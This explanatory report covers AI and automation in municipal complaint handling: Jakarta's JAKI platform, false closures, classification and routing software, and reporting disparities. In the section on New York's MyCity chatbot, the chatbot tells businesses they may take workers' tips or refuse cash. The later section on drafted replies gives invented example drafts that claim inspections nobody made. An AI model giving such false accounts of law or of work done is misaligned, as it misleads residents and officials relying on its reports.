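# AI and automation in city complaint handling: benefits, lost accountability and oversight

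## How a city complaint platform works

A city uses a complaint platform to receive residents' reports, assign them to an office and record what that office did. Most reports concern small physical problems, such as a car on the pavement, a heap of rubbish, a hole in the road or a dead street lamp. The platform holds one record per report, and staff and software update its status until somebody marks the complaint as resolved, which is called closure. If staff record a closure without having done the work, it is a false closure, and it looks the same in the database as a true one.

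Jakarta residents can send complaints through JAKI (short for Jakarta Kini, "Jakarta now"), a phone app for city services. Officers use a separate system, CRM, which city documents spell out either as Citizen Relation Management or as Cepat Respon Masyarakat, roughly "rapid community response". CRM receives complaints from JAKI as well as from email, websites and government social media accounts, as city officials explained in GovInsider's *Jakarta moving ahead in developing citizen-centric digital public services*. Both systems come from Jakarta Smart City, the digital unit of the city's communication and statistics agency.

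Each complaint goes to the body responsible for the problem. JAKI's *Siapa yang menindaklanjuti laporan saya?* ("Who follows up on my report?") lists the levels, from the urban village (*kelurahan*) up through the district and the mayor's office to the sub-agencies and agencies. City-owned companies also answer complaints. When one of these bodies submits a closure, a person called a verifier approves or rejects it. Jakarta's verifiers work in the Government Affairs Bureau of the regional secretariat. Suciati (2026), in *Pramono Orders Inspection Over AI-Manipulated Reports on JAKI App*, calls the bureau the final validator for agencies and city-owned companies.

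### One complaint, stage by stage

Suppose a Jakarta resident finds cars parked across the pavement outside a market. She opens JakLapor, the reporting feature inside JAKI, takes a picture, describes the problem and sends the report. According to JAKI's *About the JakLapor feature*, the phone attaches its location (a geotag) to the picture, and the report goes into CRM. The record now holds the picture, her description, the location and a report number.

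Officers may still reject the report at intake. JAKI's *Why is my report rejected?* lists the grounds: blurry photographs, unclear details, a named person's identity, or ethnically or religiously offensive content. *Text Classification of Public Complaint Validity With Deep Learning Approaches*, by Prayogo, Kurniawati and colleagues, describes this screening as manual work that takes more than 30 minutes per report, and counts 15,634 unclear or invalid complaints in 2023. Software could help with this work. Their experimental classifier, a language model trained and tested on 2,000 reports, distinguished valid from invalid reports with 88.8% accuracy.

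Sorting a report means giving it a category, which points to the office that should handle it. JAKI has 110 categories. In *Pengelolaan Pengaduan Pelayanan Publik*, a slide deck with data up to 2020, Nugraha, the head of Jakarta Smart City, counted 289 across the whole system. After a press visit in September 2026, Capital FM's *Can Jakarta's smart-city model help Nairobi tackle traffic, waste and bodaboda chaos?* described software that can categorise complaints, spot duplicates and pick the field team. Yet less than a year earlier, in Setko Administrasi Jakarta Pusat's *Laporan Monitoring dan Evaluasi Pengelolaan Pengaduan Masyarakat Triwulan IV Tahun 2025*, the administration of Central Jakarta, one of the cities within the province, was still asking for a filter on repeated complaints. Either the duplicate check was added in between, or it catches fewer duplicates than the article suggests.

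Routing, which means sending a complaint to the office responsible for it, starts automatically and then becomes manual. *Explanation on Report Status and What's Behind It* (Simorangkir, 2021) describes the stages by the colours residents see on screen. Red means "Waiting", when software reads the geotag and sends the report to the urban village at that location. Purple means "Coordination", when staff there either deal with the report or forward it. They should forward a parking complaint, because parking belongs to the Transport Agency. Blue means "Disposition", which JAKI's *Pending, Coordination, Disposition, Process, and Completed statuses on report* describes as an agency instructing its own sub-office. For instance, the Water Resources Office might hand a job to its West Jakarta branch. Yellow means "Process", when an office has confirmed in CRM that its staff are working on the problem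 and can no longer pass the report to anyone else.

That lock is meant to stop offices from passing responsibility to one another, which Nugraha lists among the problems CRM was introduced to fix. But it also makes a routing mistake made before the yellow stage hard to correct. An urban village that keeps a parking complaint can warn the drivers, but perhaps do little else. Setko Administrasi Jakarta Pusat found that warnings were not deterring drivers and asked for tougher sanctions together with the Transport Agency. It also told urban village staff to read a complaint's history column before forwarding it, because some complaints were still going to the wrong office.

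Someone then has to inspect the problem in person. Software does little at this stage beyond sending reminders. Central Jakarta wanted CRM's mobile version to raise an alert when a complaint had gone six hours without a response or 24 hours without a solution. Long jobs are marked EWS, which JAKI's *What is the EWS and why is my report marked with EWS?* defines as "Estimated Completion Time". Most jobs are short. In September 2025 the 262 complaints under Central Jakarta's mayor took an average of five hours each, and urban villages finished 44 of them in less than an hour.

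After visiting the site, the officer submits completion evidence, which is a photograph, note or location record offered to show that the work was done. The complaint's status then changes to "Follow-up". A 2025 decree by the regional secretary sets criteria for a finished job, and Central Jakarta reminded its urban village heads of them so that the photograph and explanation would match the complaint. Software could do more at this step than it did in early 2026. *Jakarta Govt Praises Residents for Strengthening JAKI Complaint System* (Surapati, 2026) reported in April 2026 that the city was planning live capture, in which staff take the photograph at the site inside the official app and cannot upload stored images. VOI's *DKI Provincial Government Acknowledges Allegations of Manipulation of Reports at JAKI* reported that stricter photo validation and a detector for manipulated pictures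 were also planned. By September, Capital FM reported that AI was "being introduced" into the analysis of completion photographs.

Grey is "Validation". A verifier at the Government Affairs Bureau either approves the closure, which turns the report green, or declines it, which sends the job back to the office. Simorangkir writes that the bureau may decline if conditions on site do not match what the officer reported. She does not explain how the bureau would know the conditions on site. One way to know is a field re-inspection, a visit by someone who did not do the work. The bureau, though, has around 20,857 complaints a month to verify, or close to 700 a day with weekends included, and at that rate a verifier presumably has little besides the officer's own photograph to go on for most of them. This is the desk that in 2026 passed an AI-made picture from the Kalisari urban village. (Simorangkir's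 account rests on a 2020 decree that the city has since replaced twice, but Suciati confirms that the bureau still had the final say in April 2026.)

After officers follow up on a complaint, the resident can rate the follow-up with stars and a comment, which JAKI's *Review follow-up result* calls an evaluation of the officer. *JAKI's New Feature* (Sofa, 2025) gives two details that weaken this check. The review goes to the field officers whose work it judges, and residents can review only reports they submitted within the past seven days. Because the seven days start when the report is submitted, a resident can't review a drain repair that takes eight days, so slow, difficult jobs go unreviewed.

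Residents used to be able to get a complaint reopened. In Qlue, an earlier app Jakarta used for reports, a complaint that the urban village had turned green could go back to red if other users thought the work fell short, as an official explained in Berita Jakarta's *People Can Monitor Report in Qlue Directly*. Neither Sofa nor JAKI's page on reviews mentions a low score reopening a complaint. In the Kalisari case, the bureau itself promised to re-enter the complaint and send it to the Transport Agency, according to Okezone's *Duh! Viral Laporan Warga soal Parkir Liar Dibalas Foto AI* (2026).

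### From press clippings to CRM, 2014 to 2026

Before 2014, Jakarta's complaint channel took in newspaper cuttings, emails, tweets, text messages to the governor, petitions and even demonstrations, according to *Selayang Pandang Perjalanan CRM*, the provincial government's official history. In 2014 the city launched a successor and connected it to Qlue, which supplied the geotags. Work on CRM began in 2016 to bring the channels together, and a 2017 governor's regulation required every working unit to use it. The city added categories in 2018 so that each unit received the complaints within its own authority, and launched JAKI in 2019.

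Most of the present arrangement dates from 2020, when CRM began taking in complaints from 14 official channels, JAKI began hiding complainants' details by default, and the Government Affairs Bureau became verifier. The city had already tied officials' performance pay to complaint handling by 2018, but the history lists no verifier before 2020. If the history is complete, officials' pay depended for about two years on follow-ups that no central office checked.

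The city then cut the number of channels to 13 in 2022 and to five in 2025. The Inspectorate, the province's internal watchdog, joined the monitoring in 2025, and the governor and his deputy began to receive notifications by WhatsApp. The entries for 2026 include "EWS Validation", presumably a check on offices that claim the longer completion time.

Residents were increasingly using the JAKI app to file complaints. Berita Jakarta's *CRM Data 13156 Reports Completed in March 2021 Through Citizen Government Collaboration* lists 6,675 reports through JAKI that month, a little over half the total implied by an average of 411 reports a day across all channels. By 2023, JAKI's share was 91.37%, according to Prayogo and colleagues. The shift matters for automation because the first step of routing depends on a geotag. A complaint made by email or at the mayor's office may lack one, in which case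 a person has to work out where the problem is.

### How many complaints, and what the numbers count

Jakarta received 62,571 complaints from January to March 2026, an average of 20,857 a month. For the whole of 2025, Surapati gives 195,988 reports from 50,960 users, nearly four each. Of those reports, 191,655 were recorded as resolved, a resolution rate of 97.8%, and the other 4,333 had no recorded resolution. The resolution rate is the share of complaints received that the system records as resolved, so a false closure raises it as much as a repaired road does.

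The 2025 figure averages about 16,300 a month, so the start of 2026 looks more than a quarter busier. The increase may be somewhat smaller, because Surapati describes the 2026 figure as covering various channels, while the 2025 figure counts "users", which could mean the app alone. Growth over the longer run is slower. Nugraha's deck gives about 300,000 complaints from some 85,000 people over two years, ending around 2020, and the figures from Prayogo and colleagues imply roughly 190,000 across all channels in 2023.

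Other cities count differently, so their percentages can't be compared directly with Jakarta's. Jawa Pos' *20.179 Aduan Masuk Hotline Lapor Cak Eri, Sebanyak 99,9 Persen Sudah Ditindaklanjuti* (2026) reports that agencies in Surabaya, a port city in East Java, had "followed up" 99.9% of the 20,179 complaints made to the mayor's hotline between 6 May and 30 September 2026. The hotline, a single telephone number, received around 4,000 complaints a month, and the city also has an app and the mayor's social media accounts. The head of Surabaya's communications agency said the agencies had *responded* to nearly all the complaints, but a response can be a question back to the resident. Surabaya's rate of finished repairs could therefore be lower or higher than Jakarta's 97.8%.

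### Three different uses of AI

AI in complaint handling can mean software that the city runs, software that an employee chooses to use on their own, or software that a resident uses to write the complaint. Different people control each kind, so a rule that works for one may have no effect on another.

The city's own tools include the sorting and routing described above. Jakarta is also introducing image analysis for completion photographs, and has piloted a chatbot in North Jakarta that tells people how to use local services. The city chooses these systems and can test them before launch, log what they do and switch them off. It is responsible when they send a complaint to the wrong office.

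An employee can use an image generator on a phone without the city buying any software or CRM logging the use. The Kalisari picture is an example. In response, Jakarta's regional secretary was to issue a circular banning AI in completion evidence, Okezone reported. Budi Awaluddin, head of the communications agency, said nobody had found such a picture in follow-up evidence before, which may mean that there were none or that verifiers had not been looking for them. The ban does not cover the city's own software, and the same week the city announced a plan to buy or build an AI detector. The two policies are consistent, because the ban applies to how employees produce evidence and the detector would help check it.

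The circular does not cover the tools residents use themselves, and the city does not buy them. A resident might ask a chatbot to turn an angry note into a clear description or to improve its Indonesian, and some of those 15,634 unclear or invalid complaints might then have been accepted. But the leftover complaints in Surabaya mostly lacked an exact location, which a chatbot cannot supply if the resident never mentioned it. The same tools could also produce a fluent complaint about a problem that does not exist, or a convincing photograph of a nonexistent pothole, and a field crew would make a wasted trip. Jakarta's volume figures don't show which effect is larger, because they don't distinguish complaints by who or what wrote them.

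## Sorting and routing complaints automatically

A new complaint is usually a few sentences, a photograph and a location. Before sending a crew, the city has to decide what kind of problem it is, whether somebody has already reported it, which office is responsible and how soon that office should act. Software can help with all four decisions. Amsterdam has published a fairly full account of how its software sorts complaints in the Dutch government's public register of algorithms.

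### From words to a category

Amsterdam residents used to pick a category for their report from a long list, and they often chose poorly. A quarter of all reports went under "other", according to Google's article *People think in problems*. "People think in problems and not in governmental categories," said Erkelens, whose team began asking residents to describe the problem or take a picture instead. The team then trained a model to sort the descriptions into more than 60 categories.

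The Algorithm Register's entry *Reports public space*, last changed in September 2025, describes the method. The software splits the description into words and gives each word a weight called TF-IDF (term frequency-inverse document frequency). In the standard version, the weight is the number of times the word appears in the report multiplied by the logarithm of N/n, where N is the number of reports in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. Each mention of a very common word therefore adds little weight. For example, if "rubbish" appeared in 30,000 of 300,000 reports and "the" in 290,000 (invented figures), one mention of "rubbish" would have a weight of ln(10), or about 2.3, and one mention of "the" would have a weight of about 0.03.

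The software next uses logistic regression to classify the report. For each category, the model has a number for every word, set by training on 300,000 past reports. The software multiplies the weight of each word in the new report by the category's number for that word and adds up the results. It then converts the categories' totals into probabilities. The report then goes to the department that handles the most probable category.

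Amsterdam gives the model's accuracy as an F1 score of 0.88. F1 is calculated from precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is low if either one is low. Precision is the share of the reports put in a category that actually belong there, and recall is the share of the reports belonging to a category that the software puts there. The city calls the figure "macro-weighted" in the register, which is ambiguous because a macro average counts every category equally, while a weighted average counts larger categories more. If the average is weighted, the software could fail on most rare categories and still score 0.88.

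The city also tried BERT, a neural language model from 2018, and found that it did worse. BERT is far smaller than current large language models, so we can infer little about them from this. But the result suggests that word weights work well when most reports contain a word like "rubbish".

### Photographs and large language models

Some classifiers use only the picture. *CitySolution* (2024) describes an app in which users photograph a problem and a neural network sorts it into one of four categories: "Damaged Road", "Flood", "Trash" or "Homeless People". JAKI has 110 categories, many of which would be hard to tell apart in a photograph. For example, a street lamp photographed at noon looks the same whether or not it works. The developers of CitySolution suggest adding a section for written complaints.

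Many large language models can process a complaint's picture and text together, and they don't need thousands of sorted examples. A city can give the model the complaint and a description of what each office does, then ask which office should act. This helps when a department is new or its duties have just changed, because a classifier trained on past reports would still route complaints according to the old duties.

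A language model can also identify what a complaint leaves out. *WuYu-EnvLE-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for language models in environmental enforcement, includes a task on complaints, which it describes as usually "colloquial, emotional, and incomplete". The model has to extract the time, place, responsible party, conduct and consequences, judge the reliability of the source and list any missing information. A complaint platform with this ability could ask residents for the exact location while they are filing the complaint. This could help Surabaya, where most of the leftover complaints lacked an exact location.

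Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combine similar steps in a patent application for a data company in Qingdao. Their software extracts the key facts from a complaint, then uses a language model and a knowledge base to narrow down in stages which office should handle it. They claim better accuracy and efficiency, but the application describes only a design and reports no trial.

### Duplicates

Dozens of people may report the same fallen tree. To find the duplicates, software can first select open complaints in the same category and near the same spot, then compare their descriptions. One way to compare them is to turn each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. If two lists are close enough, the software treats the complaints as one problem. *TickIt* (2025), a system that picks out urgent customer requests at the cloud platform Volcano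 Engine, removes duplicates so that similar requests don't raise separate alarms.

If the cutoff for "close enough" is too strict, two crews visit one tree. A cutoff that is too loose is worse, because the platform merges complaints about different problems and the city loses track of one of them. Suppose leaves clog two drains 30 metres apart and the platform merges the reports. A crew clears the first drain, an officer records the closure, and the second resident gets a message that her drain is fixed, though it is still clogged. This is a false closure even though nobody lied. A cautious city would link such reports without merging them, so that each resident could object before her own complaint closed.

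A second report about the same heap of rubbish, made a day after the first was closed, may well mean that the crew never came. If the software discards it as a duplicate, the city loses one of the few free warnings that a complaint was falsely closed.

### Choosing the office

A complaint's category often isn't enough to determine which office should handle it, because the same kind of problem can belong to different offices in different places. *Ontology-based Classification and Analysis of non-emergency Smart-city Events* (2017) uses a query with the request type and location to look up the responsible agency and the action it should take. Jakarta's software starts with only the location.

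The lookup depends on an accurate location, but callers describe places loosely. In Chinese cities, 12345 is the number for non-emergency government services, and 1,710 operators at Beijing's 12345 hotline have software that standardises addresses, according to China Daily. An experiment on 12345 complaints suggests that finding the right office is harder than finding the right category. *基于语义分析的智能分类和自助派单方法研究* ("Intelligent classification and self-service dispatch based on semantic analysis") tested models built on BERT and on ERNIE, a similar Chinese model. The models got the category right more than 84% of the time, but automatic dispatch succeeded in a little over 75% of cases.

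When it is clear who should handle a complaint, software can send it to them without going through intermediate offices. Zheng (2026) described one such case in a state-run newspaper. In November 2025, a resident of Hangzhou used an app to report that a bike-share station had stopped working. The system extracted the details, classified the case as one that needed a person on site and sent it directly to staff at the bike company. They found a power fault, and the station was working again the next day. This is one success that a newspaper chose to report, so it doesn't show how often direct routing works.

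Disputes over which department is responsible are harder to sort automatically, because no correct label exists until someone decides. At Hong Kong's 1823 hotline, cases involving several departments made up 3% of service requests and complaints from January to May 2026, according to a legislator's question published by the Hong Kong Government. But such cases can take a long time to resolve. Hung, in *Hong Kong’s 1823 hotline failed to resolve public inquiries*, reported an ombudsman's finding that almost 60% of the complaints 1823 had escalated took more than 30 days, and about 7.5% were unresolved after six months.

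Hong Kong departments now have seven days to decide whether to take up a district issue, and if two departments can't agree, the District Officer or another authority decides, according to TVB News' *Gov reviews 1823 hotline as CE visits centre ahead of Policy Address*. The same report describes a different rule in Beijing, where the first unit to receive a case is responsible for it. Beijing's rule should stop offices from passing a complaint around, but it also makes routing errors by the software more harmful.

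### When a person decides

A city can set a confidence threshold, a probability below which a person chooses the category instead of the software. Amsterdam's is 40%. Reports that score lower go into the category "Other", and staff at the city's Action Service Centre sort them by hand.

A 40% threshold sounds low. If the scores are accurate, about 40% of the reports scored at 40% are in the right category, so a report just above the threshold is more likely to go to the wrong department than to the right one. Most reports presumably score much higher. Amsterdam can also tolerate some mistakes, because staff move wrongly sorted reports by hand, which according to the Algorithm Register means only that it takes "a little longer". Jakarta has less room for error, because an office that has confirmed it is working on a complaint can no longer pass it on.

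Setting a confidence threshold for a large language model is harder. Logistic regression calculates a probability for each category, but a language model generates text, and any confidence level it gives is also generated text. *Auto311* (2023), on software for non-emergency calls in the United States, notes that there was still no effective way to measure confidence in text output. *SiriusHelper* (2026), an assistant for users of big data platforms, nevertheless has a language model label support requests and uses "confidence-aware routing" to reduce manual work. A city that wants to do the same should first check, on its own complaints, whether labels scored at 90% confidence are correct nine times out of ten.

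This example uses invented figures to show the effect of a threshold. A city receives 20,000 complaints, and staff spend three minutes on each one they route. If staff route all of them and are right 90% of the time, they send 2,000 to the wrong office. If software instead routes the 16,000 it scores highest, with 95% accuracy, it misroutes 800. Staff route the other 4,000 and, if they are still right 90% of the time, misroute 400, so the total falls to 1,200. The last row of the table shows a higher threshold, at which the software routes only 12,000 complaints but gets 97% of them right.

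| Arrangement (invented figures) | Software routes | Staff route | Software's mistakes | Staff's mistakes | All mistakes | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff only | 0 | 20,000 | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Lower threshold | 16,000 | 4,000 | 800 | 400 | 1,200 | 200 |
| Higher threshold | 12,000 | 8,000 | 360 | 800 | 1,160 | 400 |

The higher threshold removes more than half of the software's mistakes, but staff make nearly as many on the complaints they take over. On the 4,000 complaints moved from the software to staff, the software would have made 440 errors and staff make 400. The city therefore spends 200 extra hours to prevent 40 misroutings, or five hours for each. This is worthwhile only if preventing a misrouted complaint is worth more than five hours of staff time to the city and the resident combined.

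The table's assumption that staff get 90% of the 4,000 complaints below the threshold right is also optimistic, because these tend to be vague or unusual complaints, which people find hard too. If staff get 80% right, the total under the lower threshold is 1,600 mistakes. At 70% it is back to 2,000, and the software has saved 800 hours without preventing any errors. If the screen displays the software's guess, staff may also accept it without checking, a tendency called automation bias.

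### What cities have measured

Most of the published accuracy figures come from test sets. Researchers hold back some old complaints, run the software on them and compare its answers with the recorded ones. Amsterdam's 0.88 is presumably such a figure, as are the 84% and 75% from the Chinese experiment and the 88.8% that Prayogo and colleagues reported for screening invalid complaints in Jakarta. None of these figures measures how long a resident waits or how many times a complaint is reassigned.

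There is much less evidence from systems in use. Amsterdam's entry in the register states that the city handles reports faster because they reach the right department, but it doesn't give a figure for how much faster or the share of reports that fall below 40%. The software puts these uncertain cases under "other", which held a quarter of reports when residents chose the category themselves. Comparing that quarter with the current share under "other" would show roughly how much sorting people no longer have to do.

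Jakarta has published how long it takes to handle complaints, but not what accounts for those times. Nugraha put the average time to follow up or resolve a complaint at under seven days over two years, falling to about two days in 2020. Officials told Capital FM in September 2026 that the city could handle some problems in about 14 hours. These are the city's own figures. During the period Nugraha's slides cover, the city also tied officials' pay to complaint handling and appointed a central verifier, so the improvement can't be credited to routing software alone. If the city measures time until a complaint is marked closed, closing complaints that haven't been resolved also lowers the average.

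Zheng reports a 95.2% accuracy rate for Hangzhou's AI system, but for answering residents' questions, not for routing complaints. That figure may just be the share of questions that got a reply, since the system answered 59,370 of 62,314 questions in 2025, which is also about 95%.

Other cities have so far announced plans. Kansas City plans to use AI to categorise and route requests to 311, the non-emergency city number in much of the United States, according to Axios' *Kansas City will start using AI to improve 311 services* (2025). Hong Kong intends to use AI in 2026 to extract information from calls and emails. Beijing's draft plan for 2026 and 2027 includes a smart assistant for hotline operators, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *关于《北京市全面深化“一网通办” 推进政务服务数智化发展行动计划（2026—2027年）》的起草说明*. No one seems to have published measurements of language models dispatching calls to Beijing's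 12345 hotline, although it had records of 147 million requests for models to learn from by the end of 2024.

A city could measure the benefit inexpensively with a month-long trial. The software would route a random half of the complaints, with staff taking those below the threshold, and staff would route all of the other half. The city could then compare the two halves on time to assignment, transfers between offices and staff hours. The split has to be random, because the software would look better than it is if it got the easy complaints and staff got the hard ones.

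### Old mistakes and rare problems

A classifier learns from past routing decisions, some of which were wrong. *Hybrid Machine Learning Models of Classifying Residential Requests for Smart Dispatching* (2019) covers over 80,000 requests in Chinese and 157 responsible departments. Staff had filled the department field with abbreviations, place names and imprecise versions of department names, so it could not serve as a ready-made set of training labels. Names that were in no past record could also appear later.

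Cleaning up the names is easier than correcting the labels of complaints that went to the wrong office and stayed there, because those labels look tidy. If an urban village closes a parking complaint with a warning to the drivers, software trained on that record learns that parking belongs to urban villages. The Kalisari complaint would have had the same effect if the bureau had not promised to reroute it to the Transport Agency.

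Amsterdam retrains its model on staff corrections, which removes the mistakes staff notice. Retraining can't remove mistakes that nobody noticed, and a test set won't reveal them either, because its answers come from the same records. Suppose past staff were right 90% of the time and the software agrees with them 95% of the time. The software's true accuracy could be anywhere from 85%, if staff were right in every disagreement, which would make it worse than the staff, to 95%, if the software was right in every one. To measure the true accuracy, the city would need people who know the offices' duties to decide where a sample of complaints should have gone, without seeing where they were sent.

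Overall accuracy can also hide failures on rare categories. If 20 out of 20,000 complaints concern some unusual hazard, software that never recognises it loses only a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy. Yet rare complaints can be serious. Those listed in Nugraha's slides range from rubbish and broken street lamps to fires and suspected terrorists. A city should therefore check recall for each category, and it could send some categories to a person whatever the score. Sending them to a person only works if the software recognises the category, so a sensible addition is a list of alarming words that always trigger human review.

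### Who reports, and who waits

Software can rank complaints for crews by category, by words that suggest danger, by how many people have reported the problem or by how long the complaint has been open. New York's parks department inspects more hazardous types of problem first and also gives preference to problems with more reports and earlier reports. The number and timing of reports depend on residents as well as on the trees. If people in one neighbourhood report a fallen branch within hours and people in another take a week, the first neighbourhood will usually get its crew sooner, even though nobody at the department favours it.

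Measuring this is difficult because the city doesn't know when the branch fell. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) estimates it from duplicate reports. If an existing problem attracts reports at random at a steady rate of λ per day, the average wait before the first report is 1/λ days. Nobody can observe that wait, but the first report proves that the problem exists, so the researchers can count further reports from then until an inspector or crew arrives or a fixed period ends. Their basic estimate of λ is the number of further reports divided by the number of days observed. For instance, if a set of fallen branches drew 40 further reports over 200 days of observation in total (invented figures), λ would be 0.2 a day and the average delay before the first report would be five days.

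The researchers applied a more elaborate version to 223,416 requests about New York street trees from mid-2017 to mid-2020, accounting for the type of problem, the condition of the tree and the risk an inspector had assigned. They estimated that a hazardous tree in poor condition was first reported after 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For a less urgent root or pavement problem, the delays were 111 and 221 days. Delays sometimes differed threefold between smaller neighbourhoods. Residents tended to report problems faster in areas with denser populations, higher incomes, more graduates and more white residents.

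Liu and colleagues then added the time the department took to inspect and do the work. New York resolved the highest-risk tree problems within about two days of their occurrence in Manhattan and within 14 days in Queens. Slow reporting and slow work together account for the gap. In the Bronx, residents reported quickly but still waited a long time, so encouraging people to complain more would help some districts much more than others.

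The method assumes that people report independently, which suits potholes and fallen trees. Its results would be misleading if a neighbourhood chat group organised 30 reports of the same drain. The study also found associations, not causes. Some of them differed in Chicago, where the team analysed more than 900,000 reports, and they might differ again in Jakarta. Liu and colleagues cite research from India in which marginalised communities tended to use formal channels such as complaint systems, while dominant groups relied on informal ones. Still, the 50,960 people who reported problems in Jakarta in 2025 are a small part of a city of more than ten million, and they are unlikely to be spread evenly across it.

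Priority software could widen or narrow the gap. If it adds points for every extra report, a neighbourhood that reports three times as fast will tend to collect more points for the same fallen tree. Liu and colleagues propose ranking problems by when they probably began, instead of when someone first reported them. They also suggest giving more staff to areas where reports come late and sending inspectors there without waiting for complaints. The parks department was considering all three proposals. But the estimates depend on the times and places of duplicate reports, so a platform that merges repeated reports and discards the extras would delete the data a city needs to find where people report late.

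## Answering residents with chatbots and drafted replies

Residents who file a complaint want to know what will happen. Software can write the whole reply, but the risk depends on who reads it before the resident does.

The simplest automated reply is a status message. When a report turns green in JAKI, for instance, nobody reads the message before the resident sees it. The wording is fixed, so the message is wrong only when the record behind it is wrong. If a pothole report is closed without a repair, the resident still gets a message saying the work is done. A resident who lives next to the pothole will notice and have to complain again, but one who was just passing through may never find out.

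A chatbot composes a new answer to every question, and nobody checks the answer before the resident reads it. The answer can be wrong even when the city's records and rules are correct. A resident who gets the wrong opening time wastes a trip, but one who gets a wrong statement of the law can be fined or lose her flat.

A drafting tool writes a reply, which an officer edits and sends. The officer is supposed to catch mistakes, but automation bias can weaken that check. Mistakes that get through are hard for the resident to spot, because the letter comes from the city and concerns her own case. If it wrongly tells her that a deadline has passed, she may drop a complaint she would have won.

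### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York released the MyCity chatbot in autumn 2023 to help business owners check city rules. It ran on Microsoft's cloud platform and was part of a larger overhaul of the city's digital services, also called MyCity. The chatbot didn't handle complaints, but its failures are unusually well documented.

Reporters from two non-profit newsrooms, The Markup and THE CITY, tested New York City's chatbot in 2024. According to The Markup's *NYC's AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (2024), the chatbot answered that bosses could take workers' tips and landlords could discriminate by source of income. In one test that Quartz described, the reporters asked whether landlords had to accept tenants on rental assistance, and the chatbot answered no. The city's own website correctly stated that such discrimination has been illegal since 2008, with some exceptions.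 The chatbot also gave the wrong minimum wage and answered that shops could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids.

A few days later, Offenhartz (2024) reported in *New York City's AI chatbot* that the city had left the chatbot online. Kevin Kim, the city's commissioner for small business services, had told a panel about an Air Canada chatbot whose wrong answer on bereavement refunds led to a lawsuit. "That can't happen to government," he said, in a recording quoted in The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024).

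In Engadget's *NYC's business chatbot is reportedly doling out dangerously inaccurate information* (2024), a city spokesperson replied that the tool had given thousands of people accurate answers and that a disclaimer encouraged users to double-check responses against the links provided. This leaves residents to check the answers, but the disclaimer doesn't identify which ones are wrong, and a shop owner who could easily find and interpret the rule herself would have little need for the chatbot.

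The city later added a warning not to use the responses as legal or professional advice. It also improved some answers and appeared to narrow the questions the tool would accept, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). Narrowing the questions is probably the more useful change, because a refusal at least prompts the user to look elsewhere.

In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and listed it among possible savings. By 4 February the city had taken it down, and its page directed visitors to the main city website. Mamdani put the chatbot's cost at around half a million dollars, and building its foundations had reportedly cost nearly $600,000. The wider MyCity programme had cost $100 million when the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* concluded that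 the city had managed it poorly. The city remained interested in AI after the closure, and by July City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) described a mayor under pressure both to use more of it and to restrict it.

Neither the reporters nor the city published an error rate. The tests show that serious errors occurred on ordinary questions, but not how often, and results from 2024 models are a poor guide to how models perform in late 2026. A city can measure the error rate before launch. Its lawyers could write a few hundred questions whose answers they know, ask the chatbot each one in several wordings, and count harmful errors separately from trivial ones.

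A chatbot with a narrower task is easier to test in this way. England's Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about councils, has one that explains what the ombudsman does and how to complain. The ombudsman's public record of the tool, *LGSCO Chatbot*, names the supplier and lists the customer service manager as responsible for it. A wrong answer could still lead someone to miss the chance to complain, but the staff who run the service know the correct answers.

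### Replies that an officer sends

Councils have published much less about drafting tools. *AI in local government*, a 2026 review of 101 case studies, found that note-taking, transcription and translation were the most common uses, and that chatbots were less common. Brent Council in London is one of the few with a known project on complaint replies. In November 2023 a senior officer told councillors that the council's first use of AI would be a pilot tool to help answer residents' complaints, according to *Brent Council to trial use of artificial intelligence* (2023), a post on the local blog Wembley Matters. Brent doesn't appear to have published an evaluation, so it is unclear whether the tool saved time or went into regular use.

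A language model writes a reply by producing text that plausibly follows from the complaint and whatever else the software supplies. Replies to complaints often mention an inspection, so a draft may mention one even if the record contains none. Suppose a resident complains about cars parked across the pavement outside a Jakarta market, the urban village forwards the complaint to the Transport Agency, and nothing else happens. A draft might still read, "Our officers visited the market on Tuesday and warned the drivers." (This draft and the others quoted below are invented.) An officer who knows the case would delete that sentence. An officer in a central office with 60 replies to send that morning might not, and the resident would then be told in writing of work that nobody did.

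Invented rules and deadlines cause a different kind of harm because residents may plan around them. If a drafted reply listed a two-week deadline for reviewing a follow-up instead of JAKI's seven days, a Jakarta resident who relied on it could lose her chance to object.

The hardest failure to notice is a reply that is accurate but doesn't answer the complaint. Suppose a resident writes that a crew has cleared the same drain three times and it still floods after every storm. In the draft, the city thanks her, explains how it maintains drains and promises a fourth clearing, even though she complained that clearing doesn't work. Polished writing makes the failure harder to catch, because an officer skimming for mistakes won't find any.

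People make these mistakes without AI. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *Surrey County Council (24 023 478)* records a mother's complaint that the council's replies ignored its earlier promise to start her son's therapy within 10 working days, and that one reply referred to July 2024 although his absence from school had begun in December 2023. These are her allegations, not the ombudsman's findings. The same ombudsman did find fault with Bolton's council, which had delayed agreed actions and called a woman's late husband by the wrong name in a letter of apology, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Ombudsman criticises council for issuing apology letter referring to dead man*. An ombudsman would presumably also find fault if software had written the wrong name.

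No ombudsman seems to have published a decision on an AI-drafted council reply yet, though some have set rules for their own offices, which don't bind councils. Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman doesn't let staff use AI to generate text for anyone outside the office, and an officer always writes its letters to complainants. The *AI ethics & transparency policy* (2026) of Britain's Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman permits AI within guardrails meant to keep its output reliable and accurate. A council that adopted the Australian ban would avoid all the software failures described above but lose any time saved, and the ban wouldn't have prevented the mistake in Bolton.

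### Tying each claim to the record

Even a low error rate per claim can produce many wrong letters. Suppose a drafted reply contains five factual claims, each with an independent 98% chance of being right (invented figures). The chance that the whole reply is right is then 0.98⁵, or about 90%. In a city that sends 20,000 such replies a month, roughly 1,920 drafts would contain an error. If officers caught 80% of those, about 380 wrong letters would still go out every month.

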